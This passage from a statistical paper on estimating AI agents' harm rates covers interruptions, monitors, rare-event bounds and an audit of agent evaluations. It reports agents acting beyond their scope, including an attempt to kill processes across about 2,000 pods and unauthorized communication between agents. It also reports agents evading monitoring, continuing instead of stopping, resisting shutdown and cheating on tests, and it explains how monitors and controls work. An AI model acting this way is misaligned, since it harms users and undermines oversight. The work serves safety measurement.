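Without those links, nobody can calculate the hazard at step 10, because the number of episodes that reached it is unknown. Even the share of episodes with an irreversible action is unknown. Suppose a sample of 1,000 calls contains eight irreversible ones. If every call was its own episode, 0.8% of episodes had an irreversible action. If the calls came from 20 episodes of 50 calls each, and all eight were in the same episode, the share is 5%. Long-running agents also make more calls, so they make up a larger share of such a sample than of all deployments.

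The SWE-chat data link the steps within each session, so an Aalen-Johansen analysis is possible in principle. The remaining concern is sessions missing from the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and missing, and each deserved a success score of zero, the average score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100. Similarly, if harm came first in 1% of the captured sessions and 10% of all sessions are missing, the overall rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%.

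Abandoned sessions probably differ from the rest. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, counting a session as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, apparent novices abandoned 19% of theirs, while the other groups abandoned 5% to 7%. A dataset that is missing abandoned sessions will therefore contain too few novices who ran into trouble.

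### Harm with and without interruptions

Suppose a company records 10,000 episodes. The agent does harm first in 100 of them, a person interrupts first in 900, and the other 9,000 end in success or a safe stop.

Under its current supervision, the agent does harm first in 1% of episodes. Interruption is a competing event here, with its own transition out of the running state, so the estimate requires no guess about how the 900 interrupted episodes would otherwise have ended. This is the right figure for a company that plans to keep supervising the agent in the same way.

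A company that plans to let the agent run overnight needs to know how often it would do harm if nobody interrupted. That depends on the 900:

| Share of interrupted episodes that would have ended in harm | Harm first without interruptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 1.45% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 10% |

An analyst who treats interruptions as neutral censoring gets the second row, since 100 of the 9,100 uninterrupted episodes (1.1%) ended in harm. The records alone are consistent with any harm rate from 1% to 10%. This range is narrower than the ranges for harm without success because here the agent can still finish or stop by itself.

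Knowing why people interrupted helps only a little. In 14% of interruptions, users had enough help or wanted to take over. Even if the company could establish that these interruptions had prevented no harm, the upper limit would fall only to 8.7%.

Replaying the interrupted episodes could help much more. The company could restore 200 of the 900, chosen at random, in a copy of the original environment and let the agent continue. If 10 of them ended in harm, the estimate would be 1.45%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 1.8%. OpenAI used replays to test new safeguards, but it picked environments where the model had already misbehaved, so its results can't give a rate for ordinary use. It also cautions that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. The randomness is acceptable when estimating an average over many episodes, but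 replays that lack the live credentials or data could bias that average.

Even the 1% figure stops applying when supervision changes. Claude Code previously asked users to approve each action by default. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a new default for most of its plans, in which a classifier checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than before. Those interruptions presumably include requests for approval, so the figure doesn't mean that users press the stop key a ninth as often. But the February figures describe use under the previous default, as would any harm rate measured under it.

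Supervision can also weaken within a session. In Anthropic's tests, people reviewing commands by hand blocked about 17% of the dangerous ones early on and about 5% after 50 prompts. An agent that proposed dangerous commands at a constant rate would therefore have a rising hazard of harm as the reviewer tired.

### Weighting the uninterrupted episodes

If replay is impractical, an analyst can try *inverse-probability weighting*, which still uses the uninterrupted episodes to represent the interrupted ones. The analyst weights each uninterrupted episode by one divided by its estimated chance of remaining uninterrupted, so episodes of a kind that people often interrupt count more.

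Suppose the 10,000 episodes include 8,000 on test systems and 2,000 on live ones, which people watch more closely. To keep the arithmetic simple, each episode has a single step, and before the agent acts, the person decides whether to interrupt.

| | Test systems | Live systems |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Interrupted | 400 (5%) | 500 (25%) |
| Harm first | 19 | 81 |
| Weight of each uninterrupted episode | 1 / 0.95 = 1.05 | 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 |
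| Weighted harms | 20 | 108 |

The weighted total is 128 harms in 10,000 episodes, or 1.28%. Treating the interruptions as unrelated to the risk of harm gave 1.1%, which was too low because people interrupted most often where harm was most likely.

In longer episodes, the analyst calculates the chance of avoiding interruption step by step. If an episode has a 2% chance of interruption at each of its first two steps and a 20% chance at step 3, after a failed tool call, its chance of getting through all three is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80, or 76.8%. A harm at step 3 then counts as 1/0.768, or 1.30, harms. The 2% and 20% could come from a logistic regression that predicts interruptions from the data logged up to that step.

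The method works only if the predictors capture everything that affects both the chance of interruption and the chance of harm. Some of the obvious candidates can be measured. Anthropic classified its sessions by the user's expertise, the kind of work and the estimated value of the task, and its February study also recorded task complexity, the user's experience with the product and whether actions ran without approval. The log shows errors, commands and the files the agent touched. But Claude produced many of these labels, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying conversations to check them.

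An analyst with full logs has an advantage over most medical researchers, because they can often read the text that prompted the user to interrupt. But the user also knows things that aren't in the logs, such as that the server named "test-2" runs the payroll. In Anthropic's table, users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, so this private knowledge probably matters a lot. If the interrupted episodes in each column would have done harm three times as often as the uninterrupted ones, the true figure would be 1.84%, and the analyst could not detect the error from the data.

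Weighting also needs some uninterrupted episodes of every kind. If users always step in when the agent is about to delete a live table, weighting cannot estimate what would have happened without them. If they step in 98% of the time, each remaining episode counts as 50, and one harm more or less could change the estimate substantially.

### Monitors that record and monitors that intervene

Software can also monitor an agent. If the monitor only records, an alert marks one step of an episode that continues, and the log still shows whether harm follows. If the monitor ends the episode, the alert is another exit from the running state, and the analyst lacks the same information as after a human interruption.

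Many monitors block an action without ending the session. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer way to do the task or ask the user. Vorwerck reports that at Gusto, a software company, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained at least one such denial. These denials are near misses, and coding them as the end of the session would discard the data on what happened afterward.

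OpenAI built a different kind of monitor after the failures of its long-running model. According to OpenAI, earlier models that ran into a barrier would stop and return to the user, while the long-running model often kept trying. Its hazard of a safe stop was therefore lower. The new monitor reviews the whole run so far, can pause the session, and alerts the user, who may let it continue. An analyst would represent this with a "paused" state that can lead back to "running" or to an ending.

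A monitor that ends episodes destroys the evidence of whether its alarms were justified. A lab can recover that evidence by assigning episodes at random to a monitor that stops the agent or one that silently records. Invented results might look like this:

| | Monitor records | Monitor stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Episodes with an alert before any harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
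| Harm after an alert | 200 | 0 |
| Harm with no earlier alert | 300 | 300 |
| Harm first | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The two groups behave alike until the first alert, provided the agent can't tell which monitor it has. In the left column, one alert in five came before a harm, and 60% of harms came without a prior alert. From the right column alone, the lab would know only that the harm rate without the monitor was between 0.6% and 2.6%.

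Researchers should not let an agent cause serious harm, such as deleting a real database, to fill in the left column. For such harms, they should run the recording-only group in a sandbox, though the agent may behave differently there than in live deployment.

### How many episodes a rare harm requires

The harm rates in these examples are high enough to measure with a few thousand episodes. Deployed agents may do serious harm far less often, and a lab may see none.

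Suppose it runs 1,000 independent episodes without a harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.30%

When no harm has been observed, the upper bound on the harm rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 episodes with no observed harm, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. This calculation assumes that the lab would have noticed any harm. If its reviewers detect only half of harms, the bound doubles.

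Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within half its value, the lab needs a 95% margin of error of 0.05 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999 / n) = 0.0005

This gives n = 15,351, so the lab needs about 15,000 episodes and should expect about 15 harms. For any rare event, that margin requires about 15 observed events, so a rate of 0.01% would require around 150,000 episodes. Even then, the estimate is rough, since a more careful interval for exactly 15 harms in 15,000 episodes runs from 0.06% to 0.16%.

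Comparing two agents is even harder. If a new agent cuts the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the lab needs about 47,000 episodes with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

These figures assume independent episodes. For repeated runs of the same tasks, the standard adjustment divides the number of episodes by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts. With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. A lab that runs 3,000 tasks five times each has 15,000 episodes but only as much information as 5,000 independent ones would provide. Its 1,000 clean episodes, if they came from 200 tasks, would support an upper bound of roughly 0.9% instead of 0.3%.

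More attempts at the same tasks soon stop helping. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of attempts can make one task worth more than two independent episodes. A lab with a fixed budget should therefore usually add tasks. (Repeated runs are still useful for finding out how much the tasks differ.)

Live records are also clustered. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected come from just over 700 repositories, or about 25 each. If sessions in the same repository had a correlation of only 0.05, and the repositories were equally active, the 18,000 sessions would carry about as much information as 8,000 independent ones. Activity surely varies between repositories, which makes the loss of information larger.

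### Small risks over many episodes

If each of n independent episodes has probability p of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Harm rate per episode | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

This puts a clean test in perspective. After 1,000 harmless episodes, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one harm in the next 1,000 episodes is 95%. (It has to be, because the bound is the rate at which 1,000 clean episodes have only a 5% chance.)

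Deployments can be far larger than tests. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analyze a sample of GitHub Copilot activity from June 2026 that includes 13 million sessions by 3.2 million users. A harm with a one-in-a-million chance per session would be expected 13 times in that sample. With so many sessions, sampling error would hardly matter even for quite rare harms, but it would be difficult to find the sessions where they occurred.

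Independence between episodes is doubtful here too, because many share a model, a monitor and default settings. Suppose a company runs 1,000 episodes a day and the average harm rate is 0.1%. If the harms are unrelated, the company sees an average of one a day. If they all come from a faulty setting that appears on one day in 100 and gives every episode that day a 10% chance of harm, it sees an average of 100 on each faulty day and none on other days.

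| | Unrelated harms | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms in 100 days | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of any harm on a given day | 63% | 1% |
| Average harms on a day that has any | 1.6 | 100 |
| Chance of 100 days without harm | practically zero | 37% |

The expected number of harms is the number of episodes multiplied by the rate of harm per episode, whether or not the harms are related. But shared causes make a harmless day more likely and a disastrous one much more likely, which matters to a company that could repair two databases in a day but not 100.

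They can also make a clean record misleading. With the shared fault, the company has a 37% chance of going 100 days without a harm. It would then have 100,000 clean episodes, and the usual formula would give an upper bound of 0.003% on the harm rate per episode. The true average rate is over 30 times higher. If the company counted days instead of episodes, it would conclude only that the chance of a faulty day is at most 3%, which is correct.

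One episode can also damage many others. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of computing work on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have disrupted training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic says auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If they had gone through, any agents working on those machines would have lost their runs at the same moment, and an analyst reading their logs would have seen a cluster of crashes that seemed unrelated.

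### Why alerts per trajectory are not a harm rate

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to people for review. Across tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them prompted by deliberate tests.

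The alert rate is higher than the rate of detected harm, because many alerts come from staff who set out to provoke bad behavior, and an alert can also concern a failed attempt or a false alarm. With 1,000 alerts in 30 million trajectories, the alert rate would be one per 30,000 trajectories, or about 0.003%. Suppose that 500 of those alerts came from tests and only 100 of the rest involved actual harm. The rate of detected harm would then be about 0.0003%.

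The total rate of harm could be much higher, because the monitor may have missed some. It did flag everything that employees had reported on their own, but people tend to report what is easy to notice. A random audit would be a better check, although it could easily miss rare harms. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen trajectories without alerts and found no harm, the upper bound on the share with an undetected harm would be 0.3%. Across 30 million trajectories, that could be as many as 90,000 with an undetected harm.

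Baumann and colleagues cite a much higher figure for live coding agents. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. That is almost 200 times OpenAI's ratio of alerts to trajectories, even if "tens of millions" of trajectories means only 10 million. The two counts use different definitions, monitors and users, so the gap is weak evidence of whose agents are safer.

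Choosing a narrower denominator can reverse a comparison. Among flagged sessions, Anthropic found severe harm that the user hadn't requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If two in every 1,000 manual sessions were flagged, but six in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, harm in flagged sessions would affect 0.0126% of all manual sessions and 0.0144% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the slightly higher rate. If both kinds of session were flagged equally often, auto mode's rate would be less than half the manual rate.

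Like end-of-run totals, alert counts leave out the order and timing of events. To estimate how often harm comes first, OpenAI would need to know the step at which each confirmed harm occurred, the step at which every other run ended and how it ended, and which runs were deliberate tests rather than ordinary work. The monitor already reads the full record of each run, so much of this information may be in the same logs as the alerts.

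## What published evaluations of AI agents record

Researchers have begun to apply survival methods to language models, but most studies follow only one kind of event. A 2026 audit of agent evaluations found that none released everything needed for a full competing-risks analysis.

### Survival studies with one event

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured how long a chatbot keeps to a correct answer when a user challenges it. They asked nine models 700 academic questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. Each conversation then continued with up to eight challenges, such as an appeal to expert opinion. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations with no wrong answer after eight challenges. The dataset contained 36,951 turns.

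An abrupt change of content from one user message to the next sharply raised the hazard of a wrong answer (for GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7). But more accumulated change over a conversation seemed to lower the hazard, which the researchers attribute to models adapting. Frailty could also explain this. If abrupt changes cause failures, the conversations that survive many of them will mostly be ones where the model was unlikely to fail anyway. The quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change had a median survival of only 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

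The researchers also built a monitor that estimates the risk of failure within the next two turns. In a test on 140 conversations, 88 of which failed, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the failing conversations and at some point in 19% of the others. The monitor looks useful when 63% of conversations fail, as in this test, but if only 1% failed and it performed the same way, about one in 26 conversations with an alert would go on to fail.

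Failure had no competing event in this experiment, because the simulated user always sent the next challenge. A real user often leaves after receiving a correct answer. A 63% failure rate over eight turns corresponds to a constant hazard of 11.6% per turn. If half the remaining users also left at each turn, the constant-hazard formula would give a wrong answer in 19% of conversations. The true share would probably be lower, since the failures came at turn 5.7 on average and few users would have stayed that long. An analyst would need records of when real users leave to calculate it.

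*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting. An agent that waited to the end received double the reward. The researchers ran eight models 84,540 times, varying the persona in the prompt, whether agents could see each other's choices and whether they had to question themselves before deciding.

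Agents claimed the reward early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%. The paper gives 17.6%, apparently an average over the experimental conditions. Kaplan-Meier curves showed that some models had a nearly constant low risk of claiming early, some claimed mostly at the start, and others had a second period of high risk near the end. In a step-level logistic regression, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for an agent with a child's persona as for one with an adult's. Seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference.

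The study and a companion paper, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), code an agent that waits through all 20 steps as censored, even though it has succeeded. This causes no error here, because every run has the same length and no agent can succeed early. If agents could earn the larger reward at different steps, the same coding would produce the Kaplan-Meier error. The agents also had no way to hand the decision to someone else. If they had, the study could have shown whether an agent that stops waiting tends to break the rule or ask for help.

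The data contain something like competing events in the agents' stated reasons for claiming, which a language model sorted into seven categories. Impulse accounted for 42.6% of claims in the first six steps and 16.0% in the last six. Because these are shares of each period's claims, the drop could mean that impulsive claims became rarer or that other kinds became more common. Estimating cause-specific hazards would distinguish these two explanations.

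In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) applied competing-risks methods to the code that agents produce. They followed lines of code in 182 software projects until a later change altered or removed them, and treated different kinds of change as competing events. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people. For all corrective changes, the Fine-Gray hazard ratio comparing agent-written with human-written lines was 1.46, and the cause-specific hazard ratio was 1.49. These ratios are close because the total rate of change hardly differed between the groups. Both confidence intervals begin just above 1, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Because the study tracks lines of code, it doesn't measure how often an agent's episode ends in harm.

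### Bouke's audit of agent evaluations

Bouke audited 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 to find out whether they contain enough information to estimate the hazards of success, safe stopping and scope escape. In each evaluation, an agent takes more than one step, and the researchers measure at least one relevant behavior, such as unauthorized action, stopping on an impossible task or running out of budget. Bouke read 67 in full, 29 in part or through another source, and only the abstracts of the other six.

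Bouke's scheme has three main endings, in which the agent completes the task, stops safely or escapes its scope. It has a fourth code for runs that a monitor terminates and a fifth for anything else, such as an unverified claim to have finished. The fifth may be used often, because it would include runs in which the agent hands in wrong but harmless work.

A script then applied fixed rules to decide what each evaluation's data could support:

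| Quantity | What the evaluation must provide |
|---|---|
| Any hazard per step | A defined step, and step-level logs or counts |
| Hazard of success | Authorized completion recorded as an ending |
| Hazard of safe stopping | Safe stopping recorded separately from failure, or logs from which someone could identify it |
| Hazard of scope escape | Out-of-scope effects recorded from the environment, or a judge's labels that someone could recheck |
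| Chance of an attempt, and chance that it takes effect | Blocked attempts recorded separately from successful ones |
| Effect of a longer budget | Several budgets, or one of at least five steps |

If an evaluation counts running out of budget as failure, the script lowers the evaluation's rating for every hazard, because an analyst can't tell which of the failed episodes were still running when the budget ran out.

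| What the evaluations record | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a full outcome | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Running out of budget merged with failure | 79 |
| No statement of whether the agent knows its budget | 90 |
| Step-level records released, at least in part | 26 |
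| Everything needed for the full analysis | 0 |

Safe stopping is the outcome most often missing, and 58 of the 102 evaluations don't record it in any form. Of the 26 that record it fully, 20 also record a harm or violation. The evaluations also use 17 different units for a step, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, and hazards measured in different units can't be compared directly.

An analyst could estimate the hazard of scope escape from 11 of the 26 evaluations with step-level records, and the hazard of safe stopping from three. Some of the logs would need relabeling first. Only one evaluation, a study of whether models resist being shut down, allows both estimates, and its data can't be used to estimate the hazard of success.

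Bouke considers a different evaluation, *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), the closest to complete. In 840 runs, two versions of GPT-5.6 worked through 14 kinds of office task with a limit of 20 or 32 tool steps. Each task included an item that the agent could complete only with a forbidden tool, and no agent used that tool in any run. For a group of 84 runs, this result puts an upper limit of 3.5% on the true rate of use. Pooling all 840 runs would lower the limit to 0.36% if they were independent, but repeated runs of the same 14 tasks provide less information than independent runs would.

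According to Bouke, the released data distinguish running out of steps from failure and include both attempted and successful prohibited calls, but they don't record stopping as an outcome. This omission would matter for a model that sometimes gave up, but it matters little for these runs because Xu and Wu report that the agents did the work correctly throughout.

### How much weight the audit can bear

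Bouke, the paper's only author, designed both the model and the audit form. Bouke acknowledges that the questions favor what the model needs, and points out that they were set in advance and that a script applied the rules. This prevents later adjustments, but the standard may still be the wrong one.

It is too strict for some purposes. A team that has complete records and only wants the probability that harm comes first within a fixed budget can calculate it by counting episodes. SABER's outcome labels allow this calculation without step-level hazards. The zero in the table therefore means that no evaluation supports the whole analysis, though existing evaluations can still help estimate the probability of harm first. The finding that 58 evaluations ignore stopping doesn't depend on accepting Bouke's model.

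The labels are moderately reliable. A second coder independently answered the main questions for 30 of the evaluations. The two coders agreed 87% of the time on whether an evaluation records safe stopping at all, and 90% on whether it records an out-of-scope outcome. They agreed only 73% to 77% of the time on whether it separates blocked attempts, whether it separates running out of budget, and whether it releases step-level records. The corresponding values of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, were between 0.31 and 0.47.

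Bouke then tightened the definitions and rechecked 50 evaluations, including all those classed as releasing step-level records. Of the 550 answers from this check, 57 differed from both earlier coders' answers. Only one coder assessed the other 52 evaluations. Resolving every unclear answer in the evaluations' favor would raise the number of evaluations that fully record safe stopping from 26 to 38, and the number that record both outcomes from 20 to 27. Even then, no evaluation with step-level records would meet every condition.

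The count of 87 also needs careful interpretation because it combines effects outside the agent's permitted scope with violations of a task's specification, such as cheating on a test. These are different harms, and Bouke did not record them separately.

### What incident reports can add

Bouke also examined 22 incident reports, which provide counts but no rates. Twelve incidents occurred in evaluations and only one in deployment. In 20 of the 22, the agent produced an effect outside its scope. Six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its scope, and in another nine it is unclear from the report whether it could have. In thirteen reports, the agent continued rather than stopping or escalating, while five don't mention stopping. Only one report records whether the agent had a way to stop.

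Companies mostly write reports after something has happened and seldom count failed attempts, so the figure of 20 out of 22 doesn't estimate the chance that an environment fails to block a prohibited action. The list also depends on who publishes, because Bouke required a primary source, such as a report by the developer, an evaluator or a government body. The PocketOS deletion is not on the list.

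One report permits a comparison between tasks. OpenAI described an evaluation of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another without permission. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

This is a ratio between shares of tasks. It could greatly exceed the ratio of the hazards per step, because agents may have spent many more steps on the unsolved tasks.

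### Attempted and realized harm

An agent does harm at a given step only if it attempts something prohibited and the environment lets the attempt take effect. Bouke therefore writes the hazard of scope escape as

e = a × b

where a is the chance that a running episode contains a prohibited attempt at that step, and b is the chance that such an attempt takes effect.

Suppose 400 episodes are running at the start of step 6. The agent makes a prohibited attempt in 20 of them, and permission checks block 15. Then a, the chance of an attempt, is 20/400, or 5%; b, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 5/20, or 25%; and e, the chance of harm, is 5/400, or 1.25%. The 15 episodes with blocked attempts continue to step 7. An evaluation that recorded only the five harms could not distinguish an agent that made five attempts, all successful, from one that made 100 attempts and succeeded in 5% of them,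 because e is 1.25% for both.

Attempt and effect rates for whole runs don't give a and b per step. Bouke cites an evaluation in which one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, or 13% of the runs with an attempt. If each of those runs allowed three attempts, the chance of success per attempt would be about 4.5%.

Bouke's other example is weaker evidence than it appears to be. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit on each transfer. The software blocked prohibited transfers in one condition and allowed them in another. On tasks that required some arithmetic, the researchers report that Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. Bouke treats these as measurements from the same runs, which would give an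 attempted violation a one-half chance of taking effect.

But the attempt rate comes from the condition that blocks transfers and the effect rate from the one that allows them. Attempts should take effect where the software allows every transfer, so a rate of 41% would mean that the agent made half as many attempts there. The difference between the rates may instead come from the denominator. The study had 50 runs of each kind per condition, yet the paper gives a sample size of 100 for this comparison. If 41 runs in each condition contained a violation, the attempt rate would be 82% of the 100 runs, and the effect rate would be 41% because only the violations in the condition that allows transfers took effect. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but neither implies that an attempt had a 50% chance of succeeding in a given environment.

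Even with good data, the split is not causal. Bouke notes that the attempts an agent makes depend on its tools, the feedback it gets and any earlier blocks, while the chance of success depends on which attempts it chooses. Suppose the operator in the 400-episode example tightens permissions and b falls from 25% to 5%. The original data can't show how the agent will respond. If it behaves as before, e falls to 0.25%, but if it reacts to blocks by trying more often and a doubles, e is 0.5%.

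*The Missing Boundary*, as Bouke describes it, reports a controlled experiment in which restoring a missing constraint reduced the rate of out-of-scope effects from 62% to 0%. The tools that made those effects possible still worked, so the whole reduction came from fewer attempts.

The opposite problem arises when no attempt can take effect. Bouke, who audited an earlier version of Xu and Wu's paper, attributes its lack of violations to software that blocked the forbidden tool. If so, b was zero and the result would give no information about attempts. The current version describes a tool that would have worked, which makes the result more reassuring.

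Some evaluations record many outcomes but don't separate attempts from effects. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on tasks with added hazards, such as a message from someone with no authority to change the request. They graded each run for success and for seven kinds of failure. One kind is trying to change data in an app outside the task, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Such changes usually go through in their environment, so the count is close to the number of actual changes, but under stricter permissions it could be mostly blocked attempts. They also recorded abandonment, where the agent stops without reporting back. Abandonment shouldn't be counted as a safe stop without further checking, since the user may not know that anything is unfinished.

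### A record for each step

Bouke proposes a log with one row per step. The version below adds fields for problems discussed in earlier sections, such as errors by judges and harms discovered late.

| Field | What to enter | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Episode and task | Identifiers, type of task and batch of runs | Intervals that resample whole tasks, and separate curves for each type of task |
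| Agent | Model version, instructions, tools and permissions | Comparisons between agents |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent can complete the task within the rules | Hazards of harm and stopping when success is impossible |
| Budget | The step limit, and whether the agent knows it | The range of the curve, and whether it might apply to other budgets |
| Step | Its number, in a unit fixed in advance | The number of episodes at risk |
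| Event | Continued, success, harm, safe stop or other ending | Hazards and cumulative incidence of each ending |
| Prohibited attempt | None, blocked or took effect | The chance of an attempt and the chance that it takes effect |
| Attempt to stop | Whether the agent tried, and whether the software let it | Willingness to stop, separately from actual stops |
| Intervention | Any alert or interruption, by whom and why | The hazard of interruption, and weights for interrupted episodes |
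| End of log | Terminal event, step limit or lost log, with the cause | Correct treatment of censoring |
| Source of label | Fixed rule, AI judge or person | Correction for labeling errors |
| Later events | Recovery or further harm, with dates of occurrence and discovery | The risk of harm after success, and what follows a first harm |
| Full log | A link to the original | Relabeling under another definition of harm |

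Evaluations can easily record whether an agent knows its action budget, and this can greatly affect when it answers. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested agents whose search tool had stopped returning anything useful. Smaller models that knew they had eight actions tended to answer on the eighth, and when the researchers doubled the budget, the answers moved to the sixteenth. An analyst who used hazards from the shorter runs to predict the longer ones would have expected most answers far too early.

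Task identifiers let an analyst match repeated runs of the same task, as Zhao's method requires.

In such a log, an invented episode might produce these entries:

| Step | Event | Prohibited attempt | Attempt to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continued | None | No |
| 2 | Continued | Blocked | No |
| 3 | Continued | None | Yes, but the software did not allow it |
| 4 | Harm | Took effect | No |

An end-of-run score would show one harmful failure. The step-level record also shows a warning at step 2 and a failed stop command at step 3 that could have prevented the harm. The episode counts as at risk at all four steps, and its outcome is harm first.

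Companies may be unable to publish full logs because the logs contain customers' data. Bouke suggests that they at least publish the number of each kind of event at each step. Those counts, together with the number of episodes at risk and the number of lost logs, are enough to estimate an Aalen-Johansen curve. Outsiders can't use them to resample whole tasks or check the labels, so the company would also need to publish confidence intervals that account for repeated tasks, along with the results of a human check of the labels.
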